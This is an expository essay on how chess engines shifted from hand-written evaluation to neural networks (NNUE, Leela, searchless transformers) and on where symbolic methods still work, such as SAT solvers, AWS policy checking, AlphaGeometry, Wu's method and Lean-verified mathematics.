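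In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. Critics thought the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. According to chess24, they objected to the small hash memory, which stores positions the engine has already examined, and to the unusual number of processor cores. They also objected to the fixed minute per move, because Stockfish normally spends more time on positions that need it.

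DeepMind answered with a longer match. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 cores, as in the TCEC championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In further matches, it played a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening book, a file of prepared first moves. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) notes that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with White, though not the match.

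By the Elo formula, AlphaZero led by about 100 points in the first match and about 52 in the second. The critics were therefore probably right that the first conditions had put Stockfish at some disadvantage, although longer games also tend to produce more draws. Any critics who expected fair conditions to reverse the result were wrong. Some doubt about the hardware remains, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, which Stockfish could not use. ChessBase compared each chip to a high-end graphics card, "hardly a supercomputer", and pointed out that DeepMind had published only 210 of the 1,000 games.

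Silver and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently superior in chess. That is fair, but the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish could not show that alpha-beta was inferior, because the programs differed in evaluation and hardware as well as search.

Later results were closer. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open recreation of AlphaZero. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists an early 2019 final in which Stockfish beat Leela by 10 games to 9, with 81 draws. Leela took two of the next three titles. In the summer of 2020, Stockfish, still using its hand-written evaluation, beat Leela by 23 games to 16. At that point neither design had clearly superseded the other.

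### A network fast enough for alpha-beta

AlphaZero's network was too slow for alpha-beta search, which needs to score millions of positions per second. Yu Nasu solved this problem in 2018 for shogi (Japanese chess), whose strongest programs also used alpha-beta search. His design is called the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE.

The article *Stockfish NNUE* describes the first version for chess. Each input is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as "the white king is on e1 and a white knight is on g1". Engineers call these inputs sparse because few of them are on at once. Each king has 41,024 inputs, but at most 30 can be on, since the board has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

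The first layer holds a column of 256 weights for each input. For each king, it adds up the columns of the inputs that are on, and the result is a list of 256 numbers. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, one input switches off and another switches on, so the engine can update the old list a instead of adding up all the columns again:

new a = old a − column(knight on g1) + column(knight on f3)

Across both kings, this update takes 1,024 additions and subtractions, compared with up to 15,360 to compute the sums from scratch. A capture requires subtracting one more column. A king move takes more computation because it changes every input for that king, so the engine has to rebuild that king's list.

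The later layers have only 17,440 weights in all. They reduce the 512 numbers to 32, then to another 32, and finally to a single score. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, but the engine uses only a tiny fraction of them after a typical move. It also stores the numbers as small integers, so an ordinary processor can handle many at once. A graphics processor would not help, because sending such a small job to it would take too long.

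This suits alpha-beta search well, because the search moves between positions by making or taking back a single move, and the first layer needs little computation to update after such a change. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* puts the new Stockfish's speed at more than 50 million positions per second, half that of the old version but about 500 times that of Leela.

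### Stockfish drops its hand-written evaluation

Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer who calls himself Nodchip, put NNUE into Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept. Another shogi programmer, Motohiro Isozaki, predicted that it could add about 100 Elo. Chess.com found little difference between the new Stockfish, the old one and Leela in a 600-game tournament in 2020, but that is too few games among three engines to measure a moderate difference.

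Stockfish's volunteers could run much larger tests. When the developers merged NNUE into the main program on 6 August 2020, the project reported a gain of 93 Elo over the classical version, give or take about 2, in a test of 60,000 games. In a second test, of 40,000 games with more processor threads, the gain was 89 Elo. Copeland reported a gain of more than 100 Elo over Stockfish 11 within a month, which he equated with about two years of normal progress.

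The AlphaZero match had left open whether the classical engine's main weakness was its search or its hand-written formula for scoring positions. These tests showed that it was the formula. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and changed only how it scored positions, and it played better even though the network halved its speed.

A gain against an older version of the same engine may not carry over to other opponents. Stockfish scored 53.5 per cent against Leela in the last TCEC final before the change and 54.5 per cent in the next one. Its gain of 100 Elo in self-play did not give it a 100 Elo lead over Leela, its main rival, although Leela had also improved in the meantime and one final is a small sample.

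Later in August 2020 the developers made Stockfish a hybrid that used the network when material was roughly equal and the hand-written evaluation when one side was far ahead. A player who is a queen up is nearly always winning, so a rough score is good enough, and the hand-written evaluation is faster, which leaves more time for search. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the hybrid ran up to 10 per cent faster and gained about 20 Elo on top of the first 100. Stockfish 12, released that September, included both evaluations.

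Three years later the developers removed the classical evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, which contains the text of the original change, gives their reasons. They had kept the formula unchanged since Stockfish 12, hoping that it might supply further inputs to the network or the search, but after five releases it had not. It made up roughly 25 per cent of Stockfish's code. It was now used only in positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided, where it was worth about 2 Elo. The developers still thought it was probably the best evaluation of its class.

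The Stockfish developers ran three tests of 100,000 games each. Without the formula, the engine lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo, with a margin of error of about 1 in each case. The loss was small but almost certainly real, and they accepted it in return for simpler code. They also hoped the removal would encourage someone to build a faster, less accurate network for easy positions.

Chess Engines' *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) shows a build without the formula, timestamped 11 July 2023. The Chessprogramming wiki attributes the removal to Stockfish 16, but that version came out earlier, on 30 June. The first release without the formula was Stockfish 16.1, which also introduced the hoped-for second network, a small one for positions that are easy to decide.

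Some users were unhappy with the removal. One user in a forum discussion was interested in educational uses. A student can trace a hand-written score back to the exposed king that lowered it, which is much harder with a neural network. Another participant defended the removal as a judgement call by the maintainers, since the formula was a lot of code to look after (syzygy, 2023, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*).

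Stockfish 19 also dropped the small network in 2026, and its developers reported better play in positions where that network had done badly. By then the main network scored every position that needed an evaluation, including the lopsided ones that were the last the old formula had been used to score.

### The old evaluation in the training data

For a time, the formula also helped train the networks. Stockfish's first networks learned to predict the scores that the engine had given millions of positions by combining the formula with a search of moderate depth. If White could win a bishop in four moves, the search would find this and the score would include it, though the formula alone would have missed it. A network trained on such scores could therefore evaluate a position better than the formula could. It also absorbed some of the formula's weightings, such as how much an exposed king matters.

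The source of the scores then changed. Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, learned from billions of positions that the Leela team provided. By version 17, Stockfish's developers called Leela's open data "essential" for training. Stockfish 18 used more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them.

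Leela's networks learned from games that Leela played against itself, with no hand-written evaluation, so the move to Leela's scores is a rough test of retraining Stockfish's network without the formula. Stockfish kept getting stronger after the change, so it no longer seems to need scores derived from the formula. The test isn't clean, because the developers changed the network's design and the search at the same time. The formula may also have slightly influenced the choice of positions, if some of them come from games that older versions played.

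Leela, which uses AlphaZero's approach, still competes as an engine, but its networks also produce the scores used to train its main rival, Stockfish.

### Networks that play without search

A network that can learn to predict the results of a search might make search unnecessary. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 8,864 days if run one at a time. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates.

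The program uses the network to evaluate every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memory cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

The network did much worse against other programs than against people. In a tournament between engines, its rating was 2299, while Stockfish's was 2711 with the settings that had produced the training data and 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position. The Lichess and tournament ratings are not directly comparable because they come from different groups of players. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that the gap arises partly because people resign lost positions, while engines do not, and because engines punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes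 more severely.

The program still used search in one situation. When several moves all looked certain to win, the network could switch between plans and fail to finish the game. So if the five best moves all scored above 99 per cent, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and played Stockfish's top-ranked move.

The same tournament measured how much two self-taught engines lose without search:

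| Engine and the network output it used | Without search | With 400 simulations per move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| AlphaZero, position scores | 1992 | 2470 | 478 |
| Leela, move probabilities | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
| Leela, position scores | 2418 | 2858 | 440 |

This comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, because their builders designed them to work with search and nobody retrained them to work alone. But it also limits search to 400 simulations, which is very few by tournament standards. Even so, search added at least 440 Elo here, several times as much as Stockfish gained from NNUE.

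Later networks needed less computation and played somewhat better. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, changed how a transformer represents the relations between squares, so that a bishop's square, for example, can connect directly to distant squares on its diagonal. Choosing moves from its probabilities alone, their largest network reached a rating of 2347, compared with 2299 for the DeepMind network on the same scale, with about one-thirtieth of the computation. A slower method, which scored the position after every legal move, reached 2385, still well below the 2858 that Leela reached with search.

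Their work also contains an example of what search can miss. A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break, however large its advantage. In one game Leela built a fortress against Stockfish, which examined 11 billion positions and still scored the game at +7, a near-certain win for itself. Without any search, Monroe and Chalmers's network put the probability of a draw at 76 per cent and found the only move that saved the game. Search covers only a limited number of moves ahead, so it cannot establish that a fortress will hold for ever, but a network may recognise the pattern. According to its notes, Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses much better, partly through a method that adjusts scores according to patterns found during the search.

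Researchers have continued to build and study such networks. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained one on evaluations from Stockfish 17. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. In one test, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, but the sample was small and the opponent was well below grandmaster strength.

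All these networks learned from search. The DeepMind network and the 2025 one learned to copy Stockfish's judgements. Monroe and Chalmers trained theirs on games in which an older Leela network had examined 600 positions per move, and Monte Carlo tree search chose the moves during BT4's training. Ruoss and colleagues did not expect their method to do much better than the engine it learned from. These networks show that a player can beat nearly all people without searching during a game, but not that such a player could have been trained without search.

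### Endgame tablebases

Another old method, the endgame tablebase, involves no learning. It records the correct result of every position with a small number of pieces, assuming perfect play. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and those left unmarked are draws.

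Endgame tables give exact answers, so no network can improve on them, but their size limits them to positions with few pieces. The widely used Syzygy tables take about 150 gigabytes for positions with up to six pieces, and more than 100 times as much for seven. A table for all 32 pieces is far from feasible.

Stockfish can consult tablebases if the user installs them. Since version 16, it has displayed a special score when it finds a forced route to a position that the tables record as won. The score is 200 minus the number of moves needed to get there, counting each player's moves separately. Tablebases complement the network, which estimates the value of positions too complicated for the tables to cover.

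### The engines of 2026

Stockfish won its 19th TCEC title in April 2026, beating Reckless by 59 points to 41. Leela missed the final for the first time since 2022. According to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*, Stockfish scored 35 points in the qualifying division, Reckless 34 and Leela 31.

Third place does not prove that Leela's approach has fallen behind. Blass (2026) pointed out in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* that Reckless did slightly worse in the final than Leela had in any of the previous six finals it lost. But Leela's score in those finals has slipped from 48 out of 100 in both 2023 seasons to 42.5 in 2025. The rating list that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes for 19 April had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. That gap is much wider than their finals suggest, probably in part because Leela depends heavily on its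 graphics hardware.

Reckless is an alpha-beta engine with an NNUE network, so both finalists used the combination that Stockfish adopted in 2020. Engine developers also borrow from one another. The engine PlentyChess, whose release notes Coombs (2026) shared in *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, introduced network inputs that mark threatened pieces. Stockfish, Reckless and others then adopted these inputs.

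Stockfish 19, the latest release, dates from 5 September 2026, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) records. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, which had come out in January. The newest version of Leela in the 2026 tournament tables is 0.33, which lost the TCEC Cup final to Stockfish that same month. Both engines combine learned parts with much older methods:

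| Part | Stockfish 19 | Leela 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Alpha-beta, with hand-written short cuts | Monte Carlo tree search, guided by learned move probabilities |
| Evaluation | A small learned network | A large learned network |
| Source of training data | Positions that a Leela network has scored | Leela's games against itself, played with search |
| Endgames | Optional tablebases | Optional tablebases |

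The table leaves out one place where chess knowledge has returned to Stockfish, which is the network's inputs. The first NNUE networks received little more than the positions of the pieces. Version 18 added inputs for threats, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The old formula also rewarded good pawn structure, but developers now choose only the inputs, and training determines how much each one counts.

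## Where do symbolic methods still do the work?

Symbolic AI is no longer the leading approach, but its methods still run much of ordinary computing. They compile programs, plan database searches, choose driving routes, apply tax rules and check chip designs. In mathematics, researchers have combined them with neural networks, at first to help find proofs and more recently to check proofs written by a language model.

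### Old AI in ordinary software

A compiler turns a human-readable program into instructions for a processor. It parses the program using a grammar, builds a tree of symbols and rewrites the tree by fixed rules. Many compilers also contain a type checker, which labels each expression as a number, text or something else, and rejects a program that divides a word by two. The checker does this without running the program, so its result applies to every possible run.

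Databases use search to choose the order in which they combine tables. To find which customers in Leeds bought a kettle last year, a shop's database has to combine its tables of customers, orders and products, and a bad choice of which to combine first can make the query take hours instead of milliseconds. Ten tables can be combined in 3,628,800 sequences. A planner of the kind that IBM researchers published in 1979 estimates how much work each partial combination takes and keeps only the way of building each set of tables that takes the least. Ten tables form only 1,023 sets, so the planner can check them all.

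Many route finders use relatives of the A* algorithm, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968. They were working on Shakey, the robot to which the institute had turned when the money for neural networks ran out. A* gives each place on the map a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. The program always continues from the place with the lowest f. If h never overestimates, the first complete route it selects is the shortest one. Navigation services add precomputed shortcuts and may use a neural network to predict traffic, but a search still picks the route.

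Few people would now call any of this AI. John McCarthy, who coined the term, supposedly complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025) quotes a New York Times history of the field that goes almost directly from the founders of the 1950s to the neural networks of 2012. Avigad is a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, where Newell and Simon worked, and he could not find the word "logic" on the university's web pages about AI.

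The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an odd distinction between systems that infer from encoded knowledge, which it covers, and systems that only execute rules people have written, which it does not. The European Commission's guidelines of 2025 therefore count an early expert system for medical diagnosis as AI, but exclude a chess program that combines minimax with a hand-written evaluation function. Deep Blue would probably not qualify by that test. Much of symbolic AI moved into other fields and lost the AI label, so counting only what is still called AI would wrongly suggest that it disappeared.

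### From XCON to present rule engines

A rule engine keeps a list of facts and a list of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". It finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, carries one out and checks the rules again, since the action may have changed the facts. XCON, Digital Equipment's program for configuring computer orders, worked this way. John McDermott built it at Carnegie Mellon, and Digital began using it around 1980. A typical rule might place a power supply in a cabinet if the cabinet needed one and had room for it.

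Matching takes most of the time. Charles Forgy, also at Carnegie Mellon, reduced that time with an algorithm he called Rete, Latin for "net". An insurer might have a rule that a driver under 25 who owns a car with an engine above two litres must go to a human underwriter. With 1,000 drivers and 1,000 cars on file, an engine that starts again on every cycle may compare a million pairs each time. Rete keeps lists of the young drivers, the powerful cars and the pairs that match. If there are 80 young drivers and another powerful car arrives, Rete compares it with only those 80. Stockfish's network saves work in a similar way by updating its old sums after a move. Storing the lists makes Rete faster but uses more memory.

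This made large rule bases fast, but no easier to maintain. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year.

Forgy's algorithm remained in use after XCON. NASA used it in CLIPS, a tool for building expert systems that the agency began developing in 1985. Drools, an open-source engine that companies use for decisions such as pricing an insurance policy or approving a loan, also used it. Drools later moved to a descendant called PHREAK, which delays much of the matching until a rule might fire.

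Old rule systems can stay in use for reasons other than how well they work. The French tax authority calculates income tax with rules written in its own programming language, which dates from 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2021) found that staff increasingly needed workarounds to keep up with new laws. It proposed a better compiler rather than a neural network, because a tax calculation has to follow the statute exactly. Hospital software also uses rules, to warn doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. Even medically correct rules can trigger so many alerts that doctors stop reading them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts.

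### How a logic solver learns from a dead end

Logic solvers have changed much more than rule engines have. The basic problem is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The solver is given variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses that each require at least one of several conditions on those variables to hold. It must find values that satisfy every clause, or prove that there are none. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so a solver can't try them all.

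Suppose a shop configures a computer, and let S stand for a small case, G for a graphics card, P for a large power supply, F for an extra fan, K for a keyboard and T for a touchscreen. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", four requirements become four clauses:

- A graphics card needs the large power supply: ¬G ∨ P
- A small case with the large power supply needs the extra fan: ¬S ∨ ¬P ∨ F
- The large power supply and the extra fan use the same socket, so they cannot go together: ¬P ∨ ¬F
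- The computer needs a keyboard or a touchscreen: K ∨ T

The solver starts by guessing that S is true. That forces nothing else, so it guesses that K is true, which satisfies the last clause, and then that G is true. Now it can propagate, which means filling in every value that a clause forces. The graphics card forces P, and the small case and P together force F. But the third clause forbids P and F together, so the solver has reached a conflict.

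The solver then works out why. P and F can't both be true, and S and P together force F, so S and P can never both be true. The solver adds this as a new clause, ¬S ∨ ¬P. Combining the second and third clauses and cancelling F gives the same clause, so it follows from the old ones and rules out no solution.

Finally, because the keyboard had no part in the conflict, the solver jumps back to the point just after it guessed S. The learned clause makes P false, and the first clause then makes G false. The solver chooses a keyboard again and has a valid computer with a small case and no graphics card. A program that only undid its last guess would also have dropped the graphics card, but it would not have learned the clause. If a second component also needed the large power supply, the program could run into the same clash again for every combination of accessories.

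This procedure is called conflict-driven clause learning. Davis, Logemann and Loveland published the guessing and propagation in 1962. Marques-Silva and Sakallah added clause learning and long jumps in 1996, when symbolic AI was out of fashion, and solvers have improved enormously since. If a solver learns an empty clause, which no values can satisfy, the original problem has no solution.

SAT solvers are not guaranteed to be fast. SAT is NP-complete, and Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholar solves century-old problem with automated reasoning* explains that all the world's computers could not solve some instances in the lifetime of the universe. Solvers do well in practice because engineers' problems contain a lot of structure. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, holds that the worst-case time for SAT with three terms per clause must grow exponentially with the number of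 variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Experts were then only beginning to study the argument. Even if it is correct, a better worst-case bound would not necessarily make practical solvers faster.

Anyone can check a solution by putting its values into the clauses, but a solver's report that no solution exists is harder to trust. Modern solvers can therefore write out the clauses they learned as a proof, and a much simpler program then checks that each one follows. Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher relied on such a proof in 2024 to show that any 30 points in a plane, no three of them in a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Checking adds overhead, and Heule told Amazon Science that an overhead of 10 per cent instead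 of 150 would be "a clear win".

### Billions of queries a day

Chip makers adopted these methods early, and had a strong reason to after 1994, when Intel set aside $475 million to deal with a fault in the Pentium's division circuit. A proof covers every possible input, not just the sample checked in testing. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, automated reasoning spread to device drivers and transport systems in the 2000s, and to cryptography, networks and storage in the 2010s.

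AWS is now the best-documented case of large-scale use. Its customers write policies that determine who may reach their data, and the statements in a policy can interact in confusing ways. Suppose a policy allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from firm 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from firm 1. A request from firm 2 on network B matches both statements that allow access, but the system must still refuse it. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates the policy into formulas, and a solver either finds an outside request that could get through or proves that none exists. Such solvers handle satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT to numbers, text strings and other kinds of data.

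Zelkova's use grew from about a thousand queries a day to a billion within five years. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* put Amazon's total at more than a billion a day in 2023. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that the solver cvc5 alone now handles about a billion queries a day. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* gives the latest overall figure, from 2026, as "billions of queries daily". These are all the company's own counts, and most of the queries are probably routine checks that take a fraction of a second. The counts are good evidence that people depend on the method, but they don't show how hard a problem it can solve.

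At this scale, even an improved solver can cause trouble. If no solver answers within 30 seconds, Zelkova treats the data as public as a precaution, and a security control may then lock out the owner. Amazon's engineers had planned to replace an older solver, CVC4, with cvc5, but early versions of cvc5 timed out on some queries that CVC4 could answer and were only half as fast on many easy ones. So the engineers ran both, along with two other solvers, and used the first answer they got. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who works on cvc5, told Amazon Science that a change to such code typically does better 80 per cent of the time and worse the other 20.

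Amazon also uses proofs to check programs before it runs them. The engine that authorises requests to AWS handles a billion of them per second. Amazon replaced it after proving the new version correct and comparing its decisions with quadrillions of past ones. Because the proof was done in advance, no solver has to examine each request.

More recently the company has sold logic as a check on language models. AWS's *Prove it part 1* describes the division of labour as "LLMs generate, automated reasoning verifies." One product compares a chatbot's answer with a company's written policy, and Amazon claims up to 99 per cent verification accuracy for it. The guarantee has a gap because the product first has to translate ordinary language into logic, and the solver can't prove that the translation is right.

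### AlphaGeometry and its ablations

Researchers have also joined symbolic and neural methods more closely. In a review of AI for mathematics, Ju and Dong (2026) attribute the limits of early symbolic provers to combinatorial explosion. In Olympiad geometry, much of the explosion comes from auxiliary constructions, extra points and lines that the problem doesn't mention but the proof needs. A prover could add infinitely many points, and no fixed rule identifies the useful ones.

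AlphaGeometry leaves that choice to a language model. Trinh and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*, joined a small transformer to a deduction engine in a loop:

1. The engine applies its geometric rules to the known facts until it can derive nothing more. It also treats relations among angles, lengths and ratios as equations and solves them.
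2. If the goal is among the results, the program stops and prints the proof.
3. If not, the language model proposes a construction, and the engine starts again with the new point included.

In one example, the program has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The sides of triangle ABD are equal to the corresponding sides of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

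The engine also produced the model's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce whatever it could, and traced each result back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used a point that did not appear in the result, and these points served as examples of useful constructions. They obtained 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included constructions, and used no human proofs in training.

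Their test consisted of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. Sinha and colleagues (2024) later used the same problems in *Wu's Method Can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*:

| System | Solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 | Trinh and colleagues |
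| Full engine (rules and equations) | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Full engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Full engine with hand-written heuristics for constructions | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method alone | 10, later 15 | Trinh and colleagues; Sinha and colleagues |
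| Wu's method and the full engine | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |

AlphaGeometry solves 25 problems, but only 14 without its language model. An engineer without a language model would at least write some rules of thumb for adding points, and these bring the symbolic engine to 18. That is the better baseline, so the model adds 7 problems rather than 11. The engine contributes more, because without it AlphaGeometry could neither finish a proof nor have trained its model.

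### Wu's method

The estimate of 7 was still too high, because the comparison had left out a good competing method. In the 1970s the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün found a way to prove geometric theorems by algebra. His method gives every point coordinates, turns the hypotheses and the conclusion into polynomials, and divides the conclusion by the hypotheses. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on a line.

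For example, take a circle with a diameter from A = (−1, 0) to B = (1, 0), and a point C = (x, y) on the circle. The hypothesis is x² + y² − 1 = 0. The claim that the angle at C is a right angle becomes (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which expands to the same polynomial. The division therefore leaves no remainder, and the program has proved a theorem traditionally credited to Thales. Harder problems need many polynomials, which the method must first arrange so that it can eliminate one variable at a time.

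Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with 10 problems, but it solved 15 when Sinha and colleagues ran it again. When they added the engine's rules and equations, the combination solved 21 problems on a laptop without a graphics processor, in at most five minutes each. That cut the language model's advantage over the best symbolic program from 7 problems to 4. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems AlphaGeometry had missed.

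A difference of 4 on thirty problems is too small to mean much. The neural side also improved, with DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solving 42 of 50 Olympiad problems in 2025. So Sinha and colleagues corrected the baseline but did not reverse the result. Still, a rerun on a laptop was enough to show that an algorithm from the 1970s had been reported in a prominent paper as a third weaker than it was. Researchers have probably tested other old methods with less care than new ones, too.

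### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

Special engines suit geometry but not most mathematics. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant created by Leonardo de Moura, can express nearly all of mathematics. The user writes a theorem in exact notation, then gives commands, called tactics, that reduce it to simpler goals. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, the user might split the problem into even n and odd n. Lean would then list two goals, and the proof is complete when none remain. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step.

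DeepMind's AlphaProof treats theorem proving as a game like chess. The open goals are the position, a tactic is a move, and an empty list of goals is a win. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how much work is left, and a search adapted from AlphaZero's explores the possibilities. For training, a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove (Hubert et al., 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). Many of the translations were probably wrong, but they could still be used for training because Lean can check a proof of the statement as written.

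At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some of the proofs took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours.

Lean supplies the reward in training here, updates the list of goals after every step of the search, and checks the finished proof. According to Avigad, many researchers by then thought that the most promising systems would combine neural and symbolic methods, although they disagreed about how much AI needed something like Lean to become good at mathematics.

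### Gold medals without a proof checker

In 2025 OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad without using Lean. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet, code or other tools. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former Olympiad medallists graded them. The model solved the first five problems and, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, gave no answer to the sixth. Google's model solved the same five. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google had given it good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on the contest.

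These results disproved the fairly specific belief that a language model could not stay correct through a long proof without a formal checker. They did not show that the checker had become a handicap. Harmonic, a start-up, reported that its system Aristotle had solved the same five problems with proofs in Lean. Working in ordinary language mainly avoided translation into a formal language, and it meant that the same kind of training could apply outside mathematics. OpenAI's researchers described that wider use as their aim in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

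The drawback is that somebody has to read the proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao had pointed this out a month earlier, in a remark about training on Olympiad proofs quoted by The Decoder: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI evidently found a way around the problem in training but did not explain it in detail. Still, six problems with known answers are easy to grade compared with research mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and it acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

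### Proof first, certificate afterwards

Lean was then used at a later stage, to formalise arguments that had already been found. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A model found the arguments, people and the model wrote them up, and the model then translated each one into Lean. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify.

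On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others. Lean catches sign errors, provided someone has formalised the argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worries about the majority without a Lean proof, some of which he thinks will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

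Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement means what the paper claims. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a careless formula can be true merely because of that convention. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

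The Navier–Stokes proof had already raised a version of this problem. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct but different solution, and OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check doesn't verify the argument in the paper that mathematicians are trying to read. Lean also doesn't check originality. Experts complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used earlier ideas without proper citation.

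In this part of mathematics, symbolic methods seem to be moving from finding answers to checking them. *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* discusses OpenAI's earlier theorem prover, which searched for proofs in Lean and learned from each one it found. By 2026 the company was describing Lean as something that comes after the discovery. Other developers have moved the same way. Anthropic published a result by its model Claude on the Riemann zeta function, along with a formally verifiable proof.

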